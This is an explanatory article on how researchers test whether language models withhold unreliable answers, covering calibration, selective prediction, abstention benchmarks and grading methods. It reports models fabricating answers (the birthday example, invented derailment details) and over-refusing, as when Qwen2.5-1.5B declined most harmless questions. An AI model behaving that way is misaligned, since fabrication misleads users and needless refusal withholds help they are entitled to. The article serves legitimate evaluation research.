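# Testing whether AI models withhold unreliable answers: selective prediction, calibration and truthfulness benchmarks

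## What it means for a model to withhold an unreliable answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write false answers as fluently as true ones. Researchers therefore test whether a model withholds answers that are probably wrong. They mostly use three kinds of test. Selective prediction measures how accuracy changes as the tester removes doubtful answers. Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. Truthfulness and factuality benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring correct answers, errors and replies such as "I don't know".

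A model asked a question can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, which means replying without an answer because it does not know, is unsure, or finds the question unanswerable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

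### A disposition, and why a test can only sample it

A model is disposed to withhold unreliable answers if it would abstain when its answer would probably be wrong and answer when its answer would probably be right. Both conditions must hold across topics, wordings and stakes, because someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how it would handle future questions, such as one about an obscure person. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but fails the second condition. This always-abstain policy serves as a baseline for real models.

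Dispositions are hard to test because behaviour is only evidence of them, and it can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) uses the example of a glass, which is fragile whether or not anybody ever strikes it. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it survives the blow but is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a masker. A reply format that allows only a date could mask a model's tendency to abstain in the same way. A mimicker produces the behaviour without the disposition, as when a sturdy styrofoam dish breaks after being struck because somebody who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart. Similarly, a model that abstains whenever a question contains an unusual surname would do well on a test full of obscure people, for a reason that has little to do with its chance of being wrong. A fink can create the disposition when it is tested,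 like a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A test prompt that urges caution may work somewhat like this, by creating the tendency to abstain that the test is supposed to detect.

Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, described in the encyclopedia, suits model testing well. They hold that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Dispositions therefore come in degrees, and a few failures do not show that an object lacks one. But nobody has a good way of deciding how much each case should count. Testers have the same problem, because the questions they choose determine how much each kind of case counts towards the result.

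Sampling error can also make a small test misleading. A model that bluffs on one doubtful question in twenty has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty such questions without bluffing. One wrong answer is weak evidence of a fault, because a model that works as intended, answering only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, will still get up to a tenth of its answers wrong on average.

Each abstention also hides the answer the model would otherwise have given, so a log of abstentions cannot show whether they were needed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got around this by asking models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. They first gave the models four options and no way to abstain, then added a fifth option for abstaining.

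### Three parts that can fail separately

A model needs three things to withhold its unreliable answers. It must be able to abstain in the given setting. It needs a usable signal that differs between its right and wrong answers. And it must apply a rule to that signal, abstaining when its confidence falls below a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues separate the signal from the rule in a two-stage account. The model forms an answer with some confidence attached, then compares that confidence with a threshold. They take this account from research on humans and animals and offer it as a description of what the model computes, without claiming how the network implements it.

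A model cannot abstain on a four-option test with no option for abstaining, however good its confidence signal. Even when that option exists, a model may rarely choose it. When Kumaran and colleagues added it as a fifth option and urged caution, Llama 3.1 70B chose it on only 4% of questions, and they excluded the model from their analysis. This rate alone is not enough to determine whether Llama hardly ever produces an abstaining reply, had high confidence in nearly every answer, or had a very low confidence cut-off for answering.

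A model can also look cautious while having almost no ability to tell when caution is warranted. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. The models were judging whether to act rather than whether to answer, but the two decisions have the same structure. Twelve models could barely tell the good cases from the bad, yet their rates of answering "yes" covered almost the whole possible range, so some looked cautious and others bold.

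In the reverse failure, a model has a fair signal but a badly placed cut-off. On When2Call, a benchmark where a model must decide whether a question warrants calling a tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over the two kinds of case) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two models separate the cases about equally well but need opposite corrections, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

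Signal detection theory, long established in the study of perception, gives the signal and the rule a number each. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the standardised distance between the evidence on the two kinds of case, and the criterion, c, as the location of the threshold. For abstention, let H be the model's abstention rate on questions where it should abstain, and F its abstention rate on questions where it should answer. With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

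d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose Model A abstains on 84% of the questions it should not answer and 16% of those it should, while Model B abstains on 50% and 2%, respectively. Both models distinguish the two kinds of question about equally well, with a d′ of about 2, but Model B abstains much less readily, with a c of about 1 compared with 0 for Model A.

Real models vary in both d′ and c. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents (models that take actions as well as write text) hold off when they should, compared successive models from the same developers. Between two DeepSeek generations, d′ hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, a shift towards acting. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. These values imply that GPT-5.5, although better at telling when to abstain, did so on roughly 66% of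 the tasks where it should have, against 71% for GPT-5.4. The rate of needless abstention fell from about 21% to 9%.

In the birthday case, the prompt allowed the model to abstain. An outsider comparing the replies could also see that the answers were unreliable, because three different dates cannot all be right. The three transcripts don't show whether the model applied no suitable rule for abstaining or could not detect the unreliability within a single reply.

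### What counts as abstaining

Many replies that begin "I can't" are refusals, in which the model declines a request it treats as harmful or forbidden, whether or not it has the answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusal, where the model may be able to comply, from abstention, where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention more broadly as any refusal to answer a query, including one made to avoid harm. That definition may suit a designer who wants one framework for every reason to withhold an answer, but it causes a problem when testing reliability, because a model that declines questions about drug doses on safety grounds would get credit for caution about its own errors.

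Genuine abstentions differ in whether anybody could have answered the question. Nobody can solve a sum with a number missing, or name the third moon of a planet that has two. People do know Kalai's birthday, but this model did not produce it. Every model should abstain on a question with no answer, and the wording may reveal that it has none. Whether a model should abstain on an answerable question depends on the model, so the tester has to find out what that model would have answered.

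*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) combines answerable and unanswerable questions in one dataset. It defines the ability to abstain as withholding an answer when uncertain or lacking a definitive answer, "without compromising performance". Combining them is sensible, but a model could recognize the unanswerable questions and still invent answers to questions about facts it doesn't know, such as people's birthdays. Prompts can also obscure the difference between a question that has no correct answer and one the model can't answer reliably. Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

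### Coverage, risk and two virtues of confidence

Coverage is the share of test questions a model answered, and risk is the share of those answers that were wrong. A model that answers 120 of 200 questions and gets 18 of the 120 wrong has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 15%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines risk more generally, so that some errors can count more than others. It defines risk only where coverage is above zero, so a model that abstains on every question has no risk figure. Because a model can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions, a fair comparison needs matched coverage, with both systems answering the same share of questions.

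A confidence signal is any number that a tester reads as the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It may be the probability the model assigns to its own words, a percentage it states, or the rate at which repeated samples agree. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain calibration using the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a model's answers with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time.

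A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated. The forecasts would be useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, because they don't separate rainy days from dry ones. A model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones if it tends to be more confident in the right ones, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues improved their models' calibration with temperature scaling, a single adjustment that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. It preserves the ranking of the answers, so AUROC does not change.

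### When answering pays

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on what an error costs. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and the same reasoning works for questions. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

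p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L) = t.

The threshold t is the value of p at which answering and withholding earn the same average score. The penalty that gives a threshold of t is L = t / (1 − t). The table shows the average score from answering under three penalties.

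| Error penalty L | Threshold t | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when the penalty for an error is 3 points and abstain when it is 9, although its knowledge is the same in both cases. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for errors, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes guessing worse than abstaining on average.

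The rule can also be stated in other ways. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. In Franc and colleagues' version, a model abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the rejection cost, which is 1 − t if an error has a loss of 1.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule doesn't require the exact probability. At a threshold of 0.8, the model should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But it does have to place p on the correct side of the threshold, and poor calibration can put it on the wrong side. If the answers it gives 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it will answer them at L = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

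If a tester fixes the coverage instead of the penalty, confidence scores only have to rank the answers correctly. Franc and colleagues proved that minimising total penalty, minimising risk at a given coverage and maximising coverage at a given risk all lead to the same form of rule, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Only the way of setting the threshold differs. With the coverage fixed, the tester can accept the most confident answers until the quota is full, even if every confidence score is too high.

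### What each kind of test observes

In selective prediction, the tester usually does the withholding, by dropping the model's least confident answers and measuring the risk on those that remain. This tests how well the confidence signal identifies unreliable answers, but it does not directly show whether the model would withhold them by itself.

Calibration tests measure whether answers given with a confidence of 0.75 are correct about 75% of the time. A model needs calibrated confidence to decide when to answer under a stated penalty for errors. But these tests need not involve abstention, since a model can correctly estimate that it has a 40% chance of being right and still give the answer.

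Truthfulness and factuality benchmarks come closer to measuring what a model does, because they score the replies it produced, including abstentions where the scoring allows for them. But the reason for the abstentions has to be inferred. A model that abstains on 30% of questions may have a good signal of which answers are unreliable and a strict cut-off, or it may be generally reluctant to answer and have hardly any such signal. Comparing errors with abstentions helps to distinguish these cases, but totals collected under one scoring rule cannot show whether the model's cut-off would move if errors were penalized more heavily.

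## Choosing the questions and grading the replies

A test of whether a model withholds unreliable answers needs a set of questions and a rule for deciding which replies count as abstentions. Every model should abstain on questions with no answer, but whether it should answer the others depends on what it knows.

### Questions that no model should answer

Unanswerable questions are convenient because a tester can score the reply without finding out what the model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 of them in 20 datasets. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by removing the background information from maths and science questions. They describe six scenarios in which a model should abstain:

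- Answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer, as with an unsolved scientific problem.
- False premise: the question assumes something untrue, such as that some leopards have wings.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on a person's views, as in many moral dilemmas.
- Underspecified context: the background text lacks a fact that the answer needs, as when a medical question arrives without the patient's details.
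- Underspecified intent: the question itself is unclear, for instance because it asks about a law without naming the country.

Stale questions are unanswerable only for models trained before the answer changed. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a current-affairs dataset and labelled the questions whose answers had changed. A model trained in 2026 may know the later answers, so a tester who reused these labels would mark it down for answering correctly.

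The main measure in AbstentionBench is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall varied greatly between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set that included unsolved problems and future events to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model did best on every dataset. Averaged over all the datasets, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same recall, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary tests.

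Training a model to reason at length before answering made it abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Developers made the first model in each pair by training the second to reason, so both have the same architecture and original training. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question and then solved the altered problem.

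Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results were mixed when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but did not openly abstain.

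The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025. A newer test, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), covers later models but uses a different kind of question. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place.

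Jung and Gonen count every reply that isn't an abstention as a hallucination and divide the total by the number of questions. The factuality benchmarks discussed later instead divide wrong answers by all replies that were not correct. Across six widely used open models, Jung and Gonen's rate was 16% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33% for questions about what the name meant. The second kind of question presupposes that the thing exists, which may lead the model to describe it.

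Newer models were not consistently better. On a sample of about 1,000 invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% of questions about meaning instead of abstaining, and the later Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 42%. The newer model did better when asked for the dates of invented events, works and places, answering 14% of questions compared with 38% for the older model. The questions about meaning are the least clear-cut, because a model could reasonably infer from the words that "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, is a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole.

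The results for size agree with AbstentionBench. Within the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B failed to abstain on 51% of questions about the meaning of terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. The results for reasoning are mixed. OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did worse than most ordinary models, but its rate on the same questions fell from 55% at the low reasoning setting to 41% at the medium one. Jung and Gonen counted only replies that reached a final answer, so the 41% leaves out the many replies in which the model reached its output limit first. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning models can be worse at abstaining, but not that more reasoning always makes them worse.

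### Questions that a particular model may not know

The simplest way to find out what an abstaining model would have answered is to make it answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of four small open models to guess if unsure and never to abstain. Each version got between 35% and 61% of 1,000 short trivia questions right. A tester can then check whether the forced answer was right on each question where the model abstained under the normal prompt.

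Requiring a model to answer can reveal knowledge that it doesn't show under a standard prompt. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 867 answerable questions and 213 with no supported answer. The standard prompt let a model answer, abstain or refuse on policy grounds. Under this prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67% of the questions, including harmless ones, and got only 8% of the answerable ones right. When the prompt asked only for a best guess, the model's score implied that it got about 29% right.

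A forced answer isn't always the one the model would otherwise have given. When Llama-3-8B was forced to answer, its accuracy fell from 41% to about 35%, even though it had almost never abstained on answerable questions under the standard prompt. Either the new prompt changed the model's answers or it made the model phrase them in a way the grader couldn't match to the correct answer. To check for changed answers, Moon repeated some comparisons using only questions where the answer had stayed the same, and several results changed noticeably.

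Asking the same question several times gives an estimate of how often the model gets it right, but a few samples are too few for a precise estimate on any one question. If a model is right three times out of five, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 88%. That is too wide to tell whether the model should answer at a threshold of 0.75. The method works better for groups of questions, such as all those that a model got right in at most one of five attempts.

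Repeated sampling also shows whether a model's decision to answer or abstain is stable. Moon asked four models each of 100 questions five times, with some randomness in the replies and a stated threshold of 0.75. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions, while OLMo 2, which rarely abstained, did so on 82%. A single reply from a model like OLMo 3 therefore doesn't reliably show whether it tends to answer or abstain on a given question.

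### Why a test needs both kinds

A model that always abstains gets full marks on a test made only of unanswerable questions. Adding answerable questions reveals this policy, as the results of Meng and colleagues show. The table gives results for four of their models, with some percentages calculated from the published counts. Their reliability score is the share of all 1,080 questions that the model either answered correctly or, when no answer existed, abstained from answering.

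| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Right, answerable | Wrong, answerable | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94% | 4% | 44% | 52% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% | 34% | 30% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 0% | 41% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Always-abstain | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

Qwen3-8B abstained on all of the unanswerable questions, but also on more than a third of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call the abstentions on answerable questions unnecessary. Some may have been right, because the model might otherwise have answered incorrectly. They didn't run Qwen3-8B with the best-guess prompt, so we can't tell how many of these abstentions prevented a wrong answer.

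The top two models have the opposite problem. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions, but it answered 399 of the 867 answerable ones incorrectly and abstained on only 49. Even if it would have got all 49 wrong, it withheld just 49 of 448 potential errors, or 11%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 6% for Mistral and 55% for Qwen3-8B.

The reliability score barely reflects how few errors the top two models withhold, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero on an answerable question. If each wrong answer lost a point, Qwen3-8B would score 39 on the answerable questions and Qwen3.5-9B only 20, reversing their order. Mistral would fall to −70. Meng and colleagues varied the weight given to correct abstentions on unanswerable questions, and the top three models stayed in the same order, but wrong answers to answerable questions still carried no penalty.

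AbstentionBench uses precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, to detect excessive caution. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, but it depends on the mix of questions. A model that always abstains would have a precision of 50% on a test where 50% of the questions are unanswerable, and 90% on a test where 90% are. The abstention rate on answerable questions doesn't change with the mix and is easier to interpret.

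Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real ones that appeared at least 500 times in their document collection. Most of the models they tested abstained far more on the invented names. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success probably came from a general reluctance to answer.

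### Cues in the wording

A test with both kinds of question can still overstate a model's ability if the two kinds are worded differently. For instance, a habit of abstaining on questions about unfamiliar observatories and music festivals would be a mimicker in the sense used earlier.

Meng and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark. They trained a simple classifier on 120 of their questions, giving it only the words and short strings of letters in each question, then applied it to the other 1,080. It separated unanswerable from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although it had no knowledge of the subjects. Words such as "composer", "festival" and "was" pointed towards an unanswerable question. The classifier did this well even though the researchers had kept each question template entirely within either the training or the test portion and had avoided giveaway words such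 as "fictional".

This doesn't prove that the language models relied on the same cues. The classifier was best at detecting questions that left out necessary information, followed by those about invented combinations of familiar-sounding things, then those about a single invented name. Qwen3.5-9B's abstention rates followed the same order, at 100%, 93% and 87%, but Mistral abstained more often on questions about single invented names (98%) than on those about invented combinations (85%). Meng and colleagues conclude that high scores on these questions show how models behave on one kind of construction and do not prove self-knowledge.

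A better control uses the same question with and without the fact needed to answer it. For their maths and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues kept each original question and added a copy with the background removed. The topic and the final question are identical, so a model can't use either to tell the two versions apart. But the copies are shorter, which is also a cue. Replacing the background with irrelevant text of similar length would remove that difference.

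Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real but obscure ones, which appeared no more than 15 times in their collection. Two people rated the invented names about as plausible and specific as the rare real ones, although they found the invented events and works less specific. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.78 with those on rare names, but at only 0.31 with those on common names. The models therefore seem to react more to unfamiliarity than to anything artificial about the invented names.

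Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when studying abstention. This substitution is useful for estimating how often a model will abstain, but it doesn't show whether the model is right to abstain on rare names. A rare disease has real symptoms, and a model that knows them should give them.

Answerable questions also contain cues. A question about an obscure film, for example, is likely to be hard for any model. Moon compared a model trained to abstain with two simple policies that abstained equally often. One used only features of the question, such as the popularity of its subject, and the other used how often different models had answered the question correctly. The trained model was better than the first policy at choosing which questions to answer, but not better than the second. Moon concluded that it had learned which questions are generally difficult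 rather than which ones it would get wrong itself.

A related problem is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answer to a hard question should give it, so the main harm is that the question no longer tests anything. If it has seen an unanswerable question together with an abstention, it may repeat the abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that the training portion of CoCoNot, one of their sources, was used to train the Tülu models, and that this may affect the results for the Tülu and OLMo families.

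Contamination is difficult to measure without access to a model's training data. Meng and colleagues compared questions they judged to have a high or low risk of contamination. Mistral was 9 percentage points more accurate on the high-risk questions when they matched the groups by topic, but 42 points more accurate when they matched them by the benchmark's own categories (better-known questions, lesser-known ones and ones altered to be trickier). Such a large change suggests that the groups differed in ways other than contamination risk. Moon could check more directly because the developers of the tested models had published their later training data. Removing the 86 test questions that overlapped with this data changed none of the main conclusions. When developers don't publish their data, generating fresh questions is safer, and Jung and Gonen designed their procedure so that other researchers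 can make new names.

### Sorting the replies

Many replies are neither a plain answer nor a plain "I don't know". The table shows six possible replies to the birthday question from the previous section, with a reasonable way to record each.

| Kind of reply | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "3 July." | Answer, right or wrong |
| Hedged answer | "Probably 3 July, but I'm not certain." | Answer, with the doubt noted separately |
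| Clarifying question | "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" | Abstention if the question is ambiguous; otherwise its own category |
| Rejected premise | "There is no such person." | Abstention if the premise is false; an error if it is true |
| Refusal | "I can't share personal information." | Refusal, with no credit for caution |
| Cut-off reply | Text that ends before it reaches a date | Unfinished, reported separately |

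Benchmarks differ on these cases, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable. AbstentionBench uses a broad definition, under which a reply can count as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats, or corrects a false premise and then answers the corrected question. The language model that judges the replies is even told to count "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an abstention on a false-premise question. Meng and colleagues recorded refusals separately. Counting them as abstentions would have made Qwen2.5-1.5B seem extremely cautious.

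Cut-off replies can make a model look more careful than it is if they are graded as abstentions. In Moon's study, 99% of the replies from an early version of the model SmolLM3 hit the length limit under the rule with a threshold of 0.75. The grader classed many of them as abstentions, and the model scored higher than always abstaining would, which none of the 12 main versions did. For reasoning models, Moon counted unfinished replies as abstentions but also calculated the result with them counted as errors, which lowered the average score of the reasoning version of OLMo 3 from −0.43 to −0.94.

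Some replies both abstain and answer, for example by saying that an event is poorly documented and then giving its date. Lim and colleagues had their judge record separately whether a reply expressed an inability to answer and whether it offered an answer anyway. Abstaining replies can also include false information about something related, as Jung and Gonen found in 17% of the 64 they read. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that it had happened, then described a train derailment that also appears to be made up.

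### How far to trust the grader

Researchers usually either have another language model grade the replies or search them for phrases such as "I don't know". Moon compared both methods on the same replies. Each of the 12 model versions received 1,000 questions, with instructions to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. The main grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, judged from a reply's content whether it attempted an answer. The keyword rule counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase from a list.

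On average, the models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and the Qwen3 grader classified another 7.7% as abstentions without such a declaration. Almost all the declared abstentions came from OLMo 3. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was undeclared. The final version of Tulu 3, for instance, declared an abstention in 0.1% of its replies, but the grader found undeclared ones in another 5.1%. A tester using the keyword rule would have concluded that this model almost never abstained.

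Moon then labelled 300 replies by hand without knowing which model had written them. A separate Claude model did the same, and Moon settled the disagreements. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the Qwen3 grader agreed with 97.1% of the final labels and the keyword rule with 83.8%. On 60 replies chosen because the two methods disagreed, the Qwen3 grader agreed with 87% and the keyword rule with 10%. Qwen3 was clearly the better grader here, although the labels are not wholly independent of language models because Claude helped produce them.

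The choice of grader changed two of the study's main conclusions. With the Qwen3 grader, models answered 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. With the keyword rule, they answered 3 points less often. The second conclusion was about whether models abstained on the right questions. Moon compared each model with a policy that abstained equally often, but on the questions the model was least inclined to say it knew. On the four versions that both methods could assess, the models did about as well as this policy with the Qwen3 grader, but withheld 17 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the policy with the keyword rule. The keyword method also judged correctness differently, so not all of this change came from how it counted abstentions. With both methods, every version scored worse than a policy of always abstaining.

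The choice of grading method can have a large effect on a single model's score. For the final version of OLMo 3, Moon scored the same 1,000 replies twice, once with each method's classification of abstentions, with a penalty of 3 points for an error. An answered question counted as right if the model's forced answer to it was right. The average score was −0.27 with the Qwen3 grader's classification and −0.54 with the keyword rule's. Most of the difference came from 143 replies that only the Qwen3 grader classified as abstentions. The model's forced answers to those questions were right 18% of the time, so the keyword rule added many errors by counting the replies as answers.

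Telling the model to reply with either its answer or "I abstain" makes grading easier. With that instruction, the two methods disagreed about abstention on only 0.4% of replies. But the instruction also makes models abstain far more often, so the results don't show how often they would abstain without it.

AbstentionBench used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, as its judge. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. Its instructions included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, with a warning that the label could be wrong. A judge unsure about a vague reply may lean towards the label, which would make the tested model look better on both kinds of question. Leaving the label out of the instructions avoids this problem.

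A grader can get the overall abstention rate almost right while misjudging many individual replies. Lim and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 200 replies. The labellers weren't told which model or experimental condition each reply came from. The judge agreed with the labels 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.78. It classed 44% of the replies as abstentions, and the labellers classed 46%. These figures imply that the judge missed about 13 of the 92 real abstentions and wrongly classed about 9 of the 108 other replies as abstentions, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate.

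They cancel only because about half the replies in this sample were abstentions. Let m be the share of real abstentions that the judge misses, f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts, and a the true abstention rate. Then

judged rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

With m = 13/92 and f = 9/108, the same judge would produce these rates:

| True abstention rate | Judged rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
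| 46% | 44% |
| 90% | 78% |

Suppose a model abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. The judge's grades would put these rates at 78% and 12%, shrinking the difference from 85 points to 66. The model would seem worse at spotting unanswerable questions than it is, and more than twice as likely to abstain on answerable ones.

A tester who knows m and f can calculate a = (judged rate − f) / (1 − m − f). The correction depends on accurate values of m and f, which can vary with the model and the kind of question. Lim and colleagues took their sample partly from models whose internal activity they had altered to make them abstain more or less, so the error rates measured on it may not apply to replies from unaltered models. In Moon's study, the keyword rule agreed with the Qwen3 grader about abstention on 99% of replies from an early version of OLMo 2 but on only 87%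 of those from the final version of OLMo 3. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include replies from every model in the comparison, to both answerable and unanswerable questions.

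## Measuring confidence and checking its calibration

Grading shows which answers were right. A tester also needs a confidence signal for each answer to find out whether the model could have used it to decide which answers to withhold. Researchers commonly use six kinds of signal, which require different kinds of access to the model.

| Signal | How a tester obtains it | Access needed | Available before an answer? |
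|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer | Token probabilities | No |
| P(True) | Show the model an answer and ask whether it is right | Token probabilities, one extra query | No |
| P(IK) | Ask the model whether it knows the answer | Token probabilities, one extra query | Yes |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model for a number | Text only | Usually no |
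| Agreement among samples | Ask the question several times and compare the answers | Text only, several answers | No |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | The model's weights, graded examples | Yes |

### How testers obtain each signal

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice test, Kumaran and colleagues read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 immediately after the word "Answer:" and took the one for the option the model chose. For an answer of several tokens, the tester can multiply their probabilities:

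P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L,

where L here is the number of tokens and each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. As Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out, this product falls as answers get longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12. Averaging over the tokens reduces this effect. But the result is still the probability of a particular wording, so a model that is sure of a date may split its probability between "3 July" and "July 3".

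P(True) and P(IK) avoid this problem because the tester asks the model about the answer instead of measuring the answer's wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced both. For P(True), the tester shows the model a proposed answer and reads the probability it gives to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the network to predict this, while Moon asked the model directly. Moon offered two lettered options and averaged the results over both orders, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. Moon warns that neither number is a probability of being right until the tester has recalibrated it on graded questions.

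Stated percentages need no special access, but they depend on how the tester asks. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which o3 got simple maths problems and was asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. When the prompt also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, the average score rose from 84% to 90% and scores below 50% disappeared, although accuracy stayed at about 97% and o3 never explained its scores. Kumaran and colleagues instead had models choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models' choices separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

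Agreement among samples also works with text alone. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, its agreement is one in three. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "3 July" and "July 3" count as one. If a share q of the samples falls in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ q ln q.

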